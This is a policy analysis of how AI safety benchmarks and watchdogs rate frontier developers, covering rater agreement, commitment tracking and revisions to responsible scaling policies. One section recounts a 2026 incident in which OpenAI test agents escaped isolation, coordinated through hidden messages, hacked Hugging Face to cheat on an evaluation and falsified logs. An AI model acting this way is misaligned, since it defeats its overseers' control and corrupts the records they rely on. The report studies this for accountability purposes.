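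One reviewer could also reverse the order of Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud by raising a single grade for Alibaba Cloud from F to D-, a difference of 0.7 points. Even in a domain graded by all seven reviewers, this would raise the company's overall score by about 0.017 (0.7 ÷ 7 ÷ 6).

Larger gaps are much harder for one grader to erase. Meta scored 1.32, which is 0.44 points ahead of Z.ai. If five people graded every domain, one of them could close that gap only by lowering Meta's grade by 2.2 points, more than two full letters, in all six domains.

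The Future of Life Institute could run this test properly, without revealing any reviewer's grades, by recalculating the ranking with each reviewer left out in turn, then with each domain left out in turn. If two companies swapped places in any of these versions, the table could list them as tied. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud already have the same overall letter grade, a D-, and the evidence doesn't support ranking one above the other on the second decimal place of their scores.

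### Why sustainability ratings disagree

Investors have been comparing rival ratings for longer. Environmental, social and governance (ESG) ratings score companies on matters such as pollution, working conditions and how their boards operate. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared six agencies' ESG ratings of the same 924 companies. The correlations between pairs of agencies ranged from 0.38 to 0.71 and averaged 0.54, where 1 would be a perfect match. Credit ratings from different agencies have a correlation of 0.99.

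One agency might put a company in its top tenth while another puts it below average. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that works for any number of raters, was 0.55 in the study, below the 0.667 usually considered the minimum for even tentative conclusions.

Berg and colleagues divided the disagreement into three causes.

| Cause | Example | Share of the disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | One agency covers lobbying and another doesn't | 38% |
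| Measurement | Both cover labour practices, but one looks at staff turnover and the other at court cases | 56% |
| Weights | Both cover lobbying and labour practices, but one gives labour practices more weight | 6% |

To get these figures, the researchers sorted the agencies' 709 indicators into 64 common categories and averaged each agency's scores for each company within each category. They then estimated the weights that best reproduced each agency's final ratings. To compare two agencies, they calculated the effect of scope from the categories that only one agency covered. For the effect of measurement, they recalculated both agencies' ratings on the categories both covered, using identical weights, so any remaining difference had to come from the category scores. They attributed the rest of the difference between the ratings to the weights.

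The exact split depends partly on the method. When the researchers used a different statistical technique, scope mattered as much as measurement, but weights still mattered little. The main data are from 2014, and data from 2017 gave similar results.

The agencies disagreed even about matters of public record. Their scores for whether a company's chief executive also chairs its board had a correlation of only 0.59. Agreement was also weaker on governance as a whole (0.30) than on the environment (0.53), which is a bad sign for AI benchmarks because many of their indicators are about governance.

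The study also found what it calls a rater effect, where an agency that scored a company highly in one category tended to score it highly in others. This explained about 15% of the variation in category scores. It may be because agencies assign analysts to companies, so an analyst's general opinion of a company influences every score. AI reviewers could reduce this risk by scoring all companies on one criterion before moving on to the next.

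These results suggest that arguments about weights get more attention than they deserve. Agreeing on common weights would be fairly easy but remove little of the disagreement. Weights can still decide the order of two companies that are nearly tied, as they do at the top of SaferAI's table.

### Comparing SaferAI with the AI Safety Index

SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute both cover five companies.

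| Company | SaferAI total | Index grade for safety frameworks | Index overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | B- | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ | 2.28 |
| Meta | 21% | C- | 1.32 |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C | 2.01 |
| xAI | 16% | D | 0.65 |

The two rankings are the same except that Meta and Google DeepMind swap places. The correlation between SaferAI's totals and the Index's overall scores is 0.87, well above the average for ESG ratings. With only five companies, this figure is not very precise, but the match is unlikely to be luck, because only five of the 120 possible rankings are at least this close to SaferAI's.

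Scope can explain only part of the swap. Stelling and colleagues attribute it to their focus on explicit commitments in frameworks, whereas other assessments also cover things like safety research. The difference in scope probably explains why Google DeepMind's lead over Meta is so large in the Index's overall scores, but the Index also puts Google DeepMind ahead in the domain that covers only safety frameworks.

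SaferAI and the Index measure even that domain differently. SaferAI penalises tentative wording and found more of it in Google DeepMind's framework, which includes phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". The Index's reviewers gave one grade for the whole domain and could decide that such wording mattered less than the rest of the framework.

The two assessments also covered different versions of some documents. SaferAI's paper covers Anthropic's older policy, while the Index's reviewers saw the version that dropped the promise to pause. The Future of Life Institute also credits Google DeepMind with an updated framework that covers manipulation, misalignment and internal use of its models. It notes that SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026, so a fairer comparison would use those.

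Differences in weighting alone could explain why Google DeepMind and Meta swap places. In SaferAI's results, Google DeepMind beats Meta on risk treatment by 27% to 20%, but is slightly behind in the other three dimensions. If risk treatment carried 40% of the total instead of 25%, and the other dimensions shared the rest equally, Google DeepMind would lead by 21.8% to 21.0%. The Index's reviewers chose their own weights, so they may also have given more weight to areas where Google DeepMind does better. Nobody outside the Institute can tell which cause of the swap mattered most.

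Scores with similar labels can also cover different things. On governance, SaferAI scores Meta slightly higher than Google DeepMind, while the Index grades Meta lower. Both results could be right, because SaferAI judges only the text of each company's framework, while the Index also considers factors such as how companies treat whistleblowers.

The transparency index differs from both in scope. DeepSeek gets an F in the AI Safety Index but is in the same middle group for transparency as Anthropic and Google. A company can disclose a fair amount about how it built a model without publishing a plan for managing the model's risks.

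### Shared evidence

The Future of Life Institute used SaferAI's indicators and drew on evidence that SaferAI had collected for the safety frameworks domain of its AI Safety Index, so agreement between the two in that domain is only limited confirmation. The index's reviewers did their own grading, so agreement suggests that different people can reach similar conclusions from similar material. It can't show that the material was complete or that the indicators were the right ones. If SaferAI had overlooked an important passage in a framework, the reviewers could easily have missed it too.

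Other benchmarks overlap in the same way. The Institute used AI Lab Watch's records of safety research in its existential safety domain, so although both rank Google DeepMind above Meta, their agreement is not fully independent evidence against SaferAI's order.

If every benchmark used the same indicators, their scores would agree more but would not necessarily be more accurate. Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) oppose standardising ESG ratings because it would lock in an imperfect measure, make it easier for companies to manipulate, and remove the incentive to find a better one. They also argue that existing ratings contain useful information even though the ratings disagree. The same reasoning applies to AI benchmarks, which are much newer. To confirm SaferAI's results independently, a second team would have to choose its own criteria, find its own documents and finish scoring before looking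 at SaferAI's scores.

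## Checking promises against conduct

Even a fully independent second review may rely on what companies have written about themselves. To compare a company's promises with its conduct, reviewers have to decide what would count as breaking a promise, then find someone who was in a position to see whether the company broke it.

### From a promise to a test

A promise is testable if a reader can tell who has to act, what they have to do, what triggers the duty and when the deadline is. From these the reviewer can work out what evidence would show a breach. It is best to write this down before looking at any company's record, so that the test doesn't change to fit what the reviewer finds. The table sets this out for one of the 2024 Seoul commitments and one of the 2023 White House pledges.

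| | Seoul | White House |
|---|---|---|
| Promise | Publish a safety framework | Work with peers and standards bodies "as appropriate" on ways to identify AI-generated audio and images |
| Actor | Each signatory without a framework | Each signatory |
| Action | Publish the document | "Work with" others |
| Trigger | Signing | The work being "appropriate" |
| Deadline | The summit in France in February 2025 | None |
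| Evidence of a breach | No framework in public on that date | None possible |

Anyone could check the Seoul promise by searching each signatory's website on the day of the summit. The signatories promised to publish something, so finding nothing after a proper search is strong evidence of a breach.

A company that joined a standards body has clearly kept the White House promise, but one that never attended a meeting can say that attending wasn't appropriate. The text doesn't specify who decides what is appropriate, so even the company's internal records wouldn't show whether it broke the promise.

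"We may consider delaying deployment" is weaker still, because a company can delay, discuss a delay and release the model anyway, or never discuss the subject, all without breaking the promise. Reviewers should record such a promise as untestable, because recording it as kept would give the companies with the vaguest promises the best records.

A company can make a testable promise and still keep its discretion. It could write, "If a model reaches the threshold, our safety committee will decide within 14 days whether to delay release, and we will publish its reasons." The committee could still approve the release, but the company would break the promise if 14 days passed without a decision or if it never published the reasons.

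Some promises are testable but do not apply yet. If a company promises to halt development at a certain threshold and none of its models has reached it, the company has neither kept nor broken the promise, so the accurate entry is "not triggered".

Reviewers also need to distinguish broken promises from low standards. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) announced an earlier edition of the Future of Life Institute's index. Despite its title, it mostly compares companies with "emerging global standards", and a company can fall well short of those without breaking a promise.

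### The White House pledges, as of 2024

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all 16 companies that had signed the eight commitments by July 2024. They split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators taken word for word from the text, then looked for evidence published by 31 December 2024. The results are now a baseline for later comparisons, but they don't cover newer models.

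OpenAI came first, with 25 of the 30 points (83.3%), followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (76.7%) and Microsoft (73.3%). Apple, which signed ten months or more after the others, came last with 13.3%. The average was 53.3%. The paper lists Adobe at 36.7%, but its published averages are correct only if Adobe scored 50%, so the lower figure is probably a misprint.

Results for four of the commitments show that scores can arise in quite different ways. The score for information sharing is the average of its four indicators.

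| Commitment | Average score | What explains it |
|---|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated audio and images | 92.2% | Eight companies don't make models that produce either, and passed automatically |
| Sharing information on risks | 53% | All 16 had joined a forum, but only OpenAI and Anthropic had documented arrangements to share information with the government |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 34.4% | Eight companies scored zero |
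| Protecting model weights | 17% | Eleven companies scored zero |

The top score is high partly because companies were counted as keeping promises that never applied to them. The eight companies that do make audio or image models averaged 83.9%, which is still high. For model weights, the abstract gives an average of 17%, but the results section gives 22.9%. Eleven companies scored zero and none of the other five got full marks, so the average can't exceed 20.8%, and 17% is more likely to be right.

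Wang and colleagues gave a zero whenever they found too little public evidence, and only one of the eight commitments was a promise to report publicly, so a zero doesn't mean that a company broke its promise. The low score for rewarding outsiders who report flaws is harder to excuse, because a company that offers such rewards has good reason to publicise them.

The study also could not catch most breaches. The researchers used only the companies' own publications, not press reports or leaks, so a well-documented failure would not have lowered a company's score. They gave credit for a step in the right direction even when the company did something else that worked against it. Meta, for instance, received the point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

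Proving a breach would also require showing that the pledge covered the model in question. The July 2023 pledges covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, while those signed in September covered models more powerful than the company's own best.

Two of the researchers scored every indicator independently and agreed on 75.6% of them. That implies a kappa of roughly 0.51, compared with about 0.75 for the transparency index. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to vague wording in the pledges, such as the promise to "empower" trust and safety teams. They recommend that future commitments specify what evidence would be enough to show they had been met, and suggest that six months after signing, companies publish a report on what they did about each one.

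### Tracking the Seoul commitments

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, runs a public tracker of the Seoul commitments. Days after the deadline, it announced that most of the sixteen signatories, including Mistral, Meta and xAI, had failed to meet every part of their promises (The Midas Project, 2025).

That result combines very different failures. Meta has a framework, which SaferAI scored, while the Future of Life Institute still found none for Mistral in 2026. A tracker is more informative if it lists each part of the promise separately, such as whether the company published a framework on time, whether the framework sets thresholds, and what the company would do if a model crossed one. The tracker's grades also combine the quality of the text with any evidence that the company follows it, so they are closer to an informed opinion than a test result.

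### A dispute over a trigger

In February 2026, OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it had rated "high" for cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project accused the company of breaking its own safety framework and possibly California's SB 53, which requires large developers to follow their frameworks.

*OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the framework requires extra safeguards for models with high cyber risk, to stop them deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. The Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have put these in place before the release. OpenAI replied that the safeguards are needed only if a model also has long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex lacks it. The company said it was confident it had complied with the law.

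The actor, action and deadline are clear enough, so the dispute is about the trigger, including how it is worded. OpenAI called its framework "ambiguous" on this point and said it had clarified the meaning in the system card released with the model. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the campaign group Encode, read the documents and found no ambiguity.

The rest of the dispute is about whether the model is capable of long-range autonomy. OpenAI admits it has no definitive way to measure this, and it relied on substitute tests and its own experts' judgement. The Midas Project points out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. Outsiders can read the framework, but they can't easily check this part of OpenAI's defence.

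OpenAI's explanation would be more convincing if the company had corrected the wording before deciding to release the model. If a company can decide what its promise means on release day, the promise is much weaker than readers thought. Still, unclear wording doesn't prove that OpenAI broke the law. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation when Nolan asked, so a reviewer should record this promise as disputed and explain both readings.

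The case also fits the prediction in ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that, because the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, enforcement would depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. A watchdog group noticed the possible breach by comparing two public documents, which it could not have done if the relevant facts had been only in OpenAI's internal records.

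### What the Hugging Face investigation revealed

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. It ran many copies of them as agents, which can take actions on a computer, in an environment meant to be cut off from the internet. Some of the agents got out and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to cheat on the test.

OpenAI's own 37-page report and a 91-page analysis by the research organisations METR and Redwood Research both came out on 26 August, according to Fortune (2026). The dates below come from OpenAI's report.

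| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team sees agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, which staff trace to a cyber evaluation. The on-call team advises that the evaluation doesn't need to stop |
| 5–7 July | Staff find that agents have taken over a shared internal service. They shut it down, make fixes and resume the tests |
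| 11–13 July | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack, without knowing who was behind it |
| 19–20 July | Another alert leads OpenAI to connect the attack to its own agents |

A reviewer who examined OpenAI's documents in June would have correctly concluded that the company isolated its test agents and monitored them, and would have awarded it points for both on a checklist. The monitoring did raise an alert on 27 June. The failure was a decision by the staff who received the alert, and a company's published policies can't show a decision like that.

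The information also failed to reach the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents. OpenAI writes that in early July they did not grasp that agents were communicating with each other, although another team had seen signs of it in May. The company concedes that some early signals could have prompted an earlier response. Stopping the tests in June might not have prevented the attack, since the agents used a different security flaw in July, but it would have given staff more time to understand the problem.

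METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives a much fuller account of what the agents did. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. The agents also researched ways to falsify records of their actions. Roughly 7% of the records METR assessed contained some falsification, though all the cases it found were small experiments. This is a problem for future auditors, because an AI system may have tampered with the logs of what it did.

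Three researchers, two from METR and one from Redwood, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They accepted no payment, but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth and reviewed about 1,300 records. OpenAI provided almost 1,200 of these only for the third visit, after the team had pointed out gaps in the earlier data.

OpenAI set the scope of METR's work, which covered 26 June to 13 July and left out the events in May, the later break-in to OpenAI's own systems, the company's investigation and its planned fixes. OpenAI could also redact any non-public information except the broad scope and terms of the work. METR writes that, except where noted in its report, OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions.

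As a result, the independent report contains little about what the company did when it learned of the problem, which is what matters most for checking promises. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing an embarrassing fact that its outside investigators had no mandate to look for, but the only account of how the 27 June decision came about is its own. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication and did not check its claims.

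METR acknowledges two other weaknesses. The three researchers had far too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and METR could not rule out that they had misrepresented some of the evidence. The researchers also knew that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in, and they say this affected some of their drafting and editing choices, though they stand by their conclusions.

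Neither report was meant to judge whether OpenAI had followed its safety framework. A reviewer can use them as evidence that particular controls failed, but would have to match each failure to a specific promise before calling it a breach. Ranking companies by the number of failures they have disclosed would also be unfair, since a company that never investigates its own tests would rank first. The Decoder reports that METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and have the root causes of the most serious ones investigated, ideally by independent researchers. If every company did that, their records would be easier to compare.

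### How California responded

The incident did not trigger SB 53's reporting duty, which mostly covers incidents that have already done serious harm. At a hearing on 10 August, an official from the Office of Emergency Services said the incident "did not meet the threshold", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. At the same hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

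OpenAI lobbied against California's SB 53, but a year later it asked the state to broaden the law. It wants the law to require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could get past another organisation's security controls, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*.

Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation of the incident and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) describes a broader inquiry into cybersecurity incidents and risks involving the company, and does not cite SB 53. OpenAI told CBS News that it looked forward to providing the information and had strengthened its safeguards and notified the affected organisations.

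When OpenAI restructured in 2025, it signed a binding agreement with Bonta that included security commitments and an internal committee to review the safety of each model, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which summarises reporting by Politico. Bonta may be able to enforce this agreement too. A subpoena is only a demand for information, so reviewers should record it as an open investigation, not as evidence of a violation.

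### Who can see inside a company

Outsiders can get access to evidence that a company hasn't published by invitation or by law. The table compares the main routes.

| Who | Access | Independence | Duty to publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| External testers | Usually the model alone, often before release | They need the company's permission | None, unless their agreement includes one |
| Embedded evaluators, such as METR at OpenAI | Staff, internal records and unreleased models | METR took no payment, but OpenAI set the scope | None by law. OpenAI let METR publish, subject to redactions |
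| Auditors in Illinois, from 2028 | Evidence on whether the company follows its framework | The law requires an independent third party | A redacted summary for the public, the full report for state officials |
| The European Commission | Documents and, if those aren't enough, the model itself | It is a public authority and needs no invitation | No general duty, and it must protect trade secrets |

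External testers are best placed to check claims about a model, such as whether a filter blocks attacks. OpenAI and Anthropic, for instance, signed agreements giving the US AI Safety Institute, a government body, direct access to their models. But testers who see only the model can't tell whether staff ignored an alert.

An embedded evaluator works inside the company for a time and can ask people what happened. This is the only voluntary arrangement in the table that could have uncovered the decision of 27 June, though only under wider terms than METR had. Before treating such a report as independent confirmation, a reviewer should find out who chose the questions, who selected the data, and who could remove findings. An evaluator who hopes to be invited back may also hesitate to publish severe criticism, even if the company isn't paying them.

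Illinois passed Senate Bill 315 in July 2026, the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers. The auditors will check whether each company complies with its own safety framework, according to National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*. The state's emergency management agency and attorney general will get the full reports. California's governor vetoed a bill with a similar requirement in 2024, and the state's SB 53 has no audit requirement.

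The European Commission has the strongest formal powers. Under the EU AI Act, it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so if the documents it requests don't settle whether the provider is complying, or if it suspects a systemic risk. For these evaluations, it can request access to the source code. Reviewers may learn of the outcome only if the Commission announces a decision or a fine.

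Checking companies' promises against their conduct depends on having enough qualified people who don't work for those companies. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment on putting SB 53 into practice, concludes that California needs a stronger system for assessing developers. The report's list of contributors shows how small the field is. Since working on the report, one of its writers has joined Anthropic, another has joined California's Office of Emergency Services, and an adviser has joined OpenAI.

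Audits will also be only as demanding as the frameworks they check, so the published summaries would be more useful if they listed the clauses the auditor could not test, as well as those the company kept or broke.

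## Tracking responses over time

An auditor checks a company against the framework in force that year, but the company can rewrite the framework before the next audit. In October 2024, for example, Anthropic admitted that it had finished a round of model tests three days after its own three-month deadline. A new version of its policy took effect the same day and extended the interval to six months. Anthropic (2026) says in its archive of policy versions that the longer interval would avoid rushed, lower-quality tests. That may be a good reason, but a tracker that recorded only missed deadlines would show Anthropic improving simply because its deadline had become easier to meet.

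### Separating the company from the measure

An organisation's score can change because its framework changed or because the reviewers changed their rubric. To separate the two effects, a reviewer can score both versions of the framework under both rubrics.

| | Old rubric | New rubric |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 framework | 40% | 34% |
| 2026 framework | 43% | 38% |

The framework improved by three points under the old rubric and by four under the new one. The published scores fell from 40% to 38% only because the new rubric is stricter and lowers scores by five or six points. The fair trend is the rise from 34% to 38% under the new rubric, and the reviewer should publish it with a note that the 2025 score has been revised.

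The same people should score both versions of the framework, in random order and with the dates removed, because reviewers' standards can change even when the rubric stays the same. If the framework improved under one rubric but not the other, the reviewer should report both results and identify the criteria responsible for the difference.

### Comparing two versions of a policy

Before rescoring, the reviewer needs to know what changed in the text:

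1. Archive every version, with the date it took effect and any change log.
2. Match each clause in the old version to its counterpart in the new one, and list the clauses that have none.
3. Classify each change as stronger, weaker, clearer or moved.
4. Record the company's stated reason, and ask for one if it gave none.
5. Score the old version again under the current rubric.

A change is "stronger" if it forbids something the old text allowed or adds a duty, and "weaker" if it allows something the old text forbade or removes a duty. It is "clearer" if it settles an ambiguity without changing what the company may do, and "moved" if the same duty now appears elsewhere. Some changes need two labels, because a company can weaken a clause while moving it.

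Stelling and colleagues found that companies had weakened some commitments without a clear justification, and they examined how such revisions affected scores. They point out that without change logs and reasons, outsiders can't easily tell sensible adaptation from backsliding. They also argue that when a company states its risk tolerance, everyone has a baseline that makes any later loosening easy to see.

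Anthropic's archive has every version of its policy since 2023, with marked-up copies showing the edits for most of the smaller revisions. It has no marked-up copy for version 3.0, the biggest revision, and the policy's change log covers that version in two sentences and a link. Reviewers therefore have to match the clauses in version 3.0 to those in the previous version themselves.

### What happened to Anthropic's pledge to pause

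The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), from 2023, committed the company to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) is version 2.2, the last before the rewrite. It defines ASL-3 as a set of safeguards against misuse and against theft by criminals and most other attackers. If a model needed these safeguards and Anthropic could not provide them or an adequate substitute, the company would withdraw the model or delete its weights. It would also "pause training" of any model at least as capable until ASL-3 security was in place.

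By February 2026 that clause had little remaining effect, because Anthropic had introduced ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025. The introduction also made a broader promise not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. That promise still mattered because it extended to more capable models, for which Anthropic had mostly not yet defined the safeguards.

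A footnote also made an exception to the promise, allowing Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if a rival passed a capability threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall level of risk and press the US government to regulate.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it recommends for the whole industry. The policy still requires the company to delay in two situations.

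| If Anthropic's safeguards are inadequate and | Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has a clear lead | Restrict deployment and further training | Delay until the risk is contained or the lead is gone |
| All close rivals have strong safeguards | Restrict deployment and further training | Delay until Anthropic matches them |
| A close rival has weak safeguards | Restrict both, unless Anthropic uses the exception | No duty to delay |

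The last row is the most important because it describes the situation Anthropic says it expects. Under version 2.2, the company had to restrict its models unless it invoked an exception, but under version 3.0 it may continue unless specific conditions are met. Anthropic also decides whether those conditions are met, and for the first row it needs "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon catch up.

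The delays in version 3.0 apply only to "highly capable" models, which for now means those that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one. A model that could help a novice make a biological weapon doesn't trigger them, but Anthropic commits to maintaining or improving its ASL-3 protections for such a model.

PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* reported that the commitment was "now gone". Only the unconditional promise is gone. Anthropic could still break the conditional promise that replaced it, so a tracker should record the change as "weaker, now conditional".

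### What else changed in version 3.0

| Subject | Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public reporting | Summaries of risk assessments when Anthropic deploys a model | A Risk Report every three to six months, with some redactions | Stronger |
| Outside review of risk assessments | Ask experts for comments | Have an outsider publish a review if the report covers highly capable models and has significant redactions | Stronger |
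| Going ahead mainly because rivals pose similar risks | No separate approval step | The board and an independent trust must approve | Stronger |
| Telling the public about breaches | Anthropic "will" periodically release information | Anthropic "may" give public notice | Weaker |
| Cyber operations | On a list of capabilities to keep assessing | Not listed | Weaker |
| Models that pursue the wrong goals | Explain how Anthropic has reduced the risk to acceptable levels, once a model can replace a junior researcher | Describe the level of risk in Risk Reports | Moved and weaker |

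Removing the cyber entry matters less than it seems, because Anthropic had promised only to study the risk and had set no threshold for it. The new thresholds also leave out radiological and nuclear weapons, which version 2.2 grouped with chemical and biological ones. Someone who read only the announcement of version 3.0 could easily miss both omissions.

It would be a mistake to offset the changes that weaken a policy against those that strengthen it and conclude that they balance out. A total score can have the same problem. On SaferAI's scale, Anthropic would drop about 1.6 points if it lost all credit for the pause. A gain of 25 percentage points on criteria worth 6.5% of the total would leave the score unchanged, even though the best-known promise in the industry had gone. A review should therefore publish the list of changed clauses next to the total.

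### Small revisions after the big one

Anthropic revised its *Responsible Scaling Policy* four more times between April and July 2026, ending with version 3.4. That version's change log describes the April changes as mostly clarifications. One of them added a line saying that Anthropic "would strongly consider pausing" even where no rule requires it. The line makes the policy clearer but no stronger, because Anthropic was already free to pause and can consider pausing without ever doing so.

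Another clarification, of the phrase "compress two years of AI progress into one", may have changed more. The phrase could mean doubling researchers' productivity or doubling the overall rate of progress. In April, Anthropic said it meant the overall rate. In July, it added that a model would not cross the threshold if AI tools greatly sped up research but other factors kept the overall rate of progress steady.

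Anthropic's reason is that progress in that situation might continue at the same rate, whereas the threshold is meant to catch a dramatic acceleration. But crossing the threshold also triggers the conditional delays and the compulsory outside review. Productivity would probably double before overall progress does, so anyone who had read the policy as referring to productivity should record that the change made it both clearer and weaker.

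Other revisions are easier to classify as stronger or weaker. In April Anthropic strengthened its commitments by giving the independent trust power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. In July it weakened another commitment, promising to show unredacted Risk Reports to at least 200 employees instead of all staff with regular clearance. Anthropic says it made this change because the company is growing and some of the information is very sensitive.

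Version 3.0 also introduced a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of public goals that Anthropic grades itself on but doesn't treat as binding. Reviewers need to save the original wording of each goal, because a company can replace a hard goal with an easy one and then report success. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) helps by keeping old goals alongside their outcomes. In February 2026, the company set a goal of finding ways round its filters at least as well as all its bug bounty participants combined. It reported meeting that goal on 6 October, almost three months early. The entry shows what Anthropic promised and when, but Anthropic itself made the comparison behind the result.

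### Anthropic's reasons and the critics' case

Anthropic (2026) gives three reasons for the rewrite. It found that capability thresholds were much harder to apply than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high. Slower laboratory trials were also inconclusive, and more powerful models were available by the time the trials finished.

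The company's second reason is that the US government had shown little interest in safety rules. The third is that one company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements alone. Anthropic cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which says that security against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined the higher safeguards loosely enough to comply, but says this would have undermined the spirit of the policy.

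Thresholds are hard to measure, which is a reason to rewrite them, or to act cautiously when a result is unclear, as Anthropic says it did. That difficulty doesn't justify letting the company continue after a model has clearly crossed one. The argument for letting it continue is that if a careful developer stops and careless ones don't, the careless ones set the pace. PC Gamer reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

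In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi credits Anthropic with announcing the change before breaking the old rule. But he argues that people had relied on the promise, and that abandoning it makes future agreements between AI companies and governments harder. He notes that Holden Karnofsky, who argued for the rewrite, considers the earlier strategy of specific commitments a mistake and prefers aspirational goals. In a second post, thezvi calls the new policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments", because Anthropic can change it at any time.

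Anthropic could also change the old policy at any time, and did, but the critics are right that something was lost. In version 2.2, Anthropic said what it would do if it failed to protect a dangerous model, and the exception required it to explain itself publicly. Under version 3.0, outsiders have to guess how Anthropic will judge its competitors. The new reports don't replace the old promise, though the competition argument may justify losing it.

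Anthropic later paused the general release of new advanced models, in November 2026, and delayed the early training of its next one by six weeks, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the delays costly and said the training delay was a proactive step, not a response to a particular danger. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an essay published at the same time, Amodei (2026) argues for slowing down but still describes pausing AI development in general as "infeasible and undesirable".

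A tracker should record these steps as conduct and leave the entry for the pledge unchanged. They are evidence against the suspicion that Anthropic would never again let safety interfere with its business plans. But the company chose the length of the delay and can end it at any time, so outsiders have no more reason than before to expect another delay.

### Revisions at other companies

The Future of Life Institute reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally near certain red lines, which its reviewers call "moving goalposts". The finding suggests that competition is affecting the whole industry, but "weakened or voided" covers very different changes. A company that added an exception for reckless rivals would get the same description as one that deleted its pledge. To compare the four companies, a reviewer would have to set the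 old and new wording of each pledge side by side, as in the table for Anthropic.

A tracker should list exceptions that depend on rivals in a separate column. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies measure risk relative to their competitors, and they warn that this could let standards fall across the industry. Suppose each of three developers promises to match the safeguards of the weakest. If one relaxes its safeguards, the other two may follow without breaking their promises, and a tracker that checked only whether companies kept their promises would record no failures.

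### Grade changes in the AI Safety Index

The Institute published its first index in 2024 and now publishes two a year. Of the eight companies graded in Winter 2025, four received a lower letter grade in the Summer 2026 edition, one received a higher grade and three stayed the same. The Summer edition also adds Mistral. Its summary gives the earlier results only as letters, but if the Institute rounded down in both editions, those letters limit how much each company's score can have changed.

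| Company | Winter 2025 grade | Summer 2026 score | Possible change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | −0.03 to +0.36 |
| OpenAI | C+ | 2.28 | −0.41 to −0.02 |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | −0.28 to +0.01 |
| Meta | D | 1.32 | +0.03 to +0.32 |
| Z.ai | D | 0.88 | −0.41 to −0.12 |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | −0.12 to +0.17 |
| xAI | D | 0.65 | −0.64 to −0.35 |
| DeepSeek | D | 0.47 | −0.82 to −0.53 |

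OpenAI's fall from C+ to C may therefore be trivial. Its score is 0.02 below the C+ boundary. If three people graded a domain, one of them could have closed that gap by raising OpenAI's grade in that domain from C+ to B-, which would add 0.4 ÷ 3 ÷ 6, or 0.022 points, to its overall score. With seven graders, one would have had to raise the domain grade by 0.84 points, nearly a full letter. The overall score could have fallen by as much as 0.41 given these letter grades, but the change of grade alone is not evidence that it fell that far.

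Google DeepMind's grade stayed at C, but its score could still have fallen further than OpenAI's. The drops at xAI and DeepSeek are too large to have come from one reviewer regrading a single domain.

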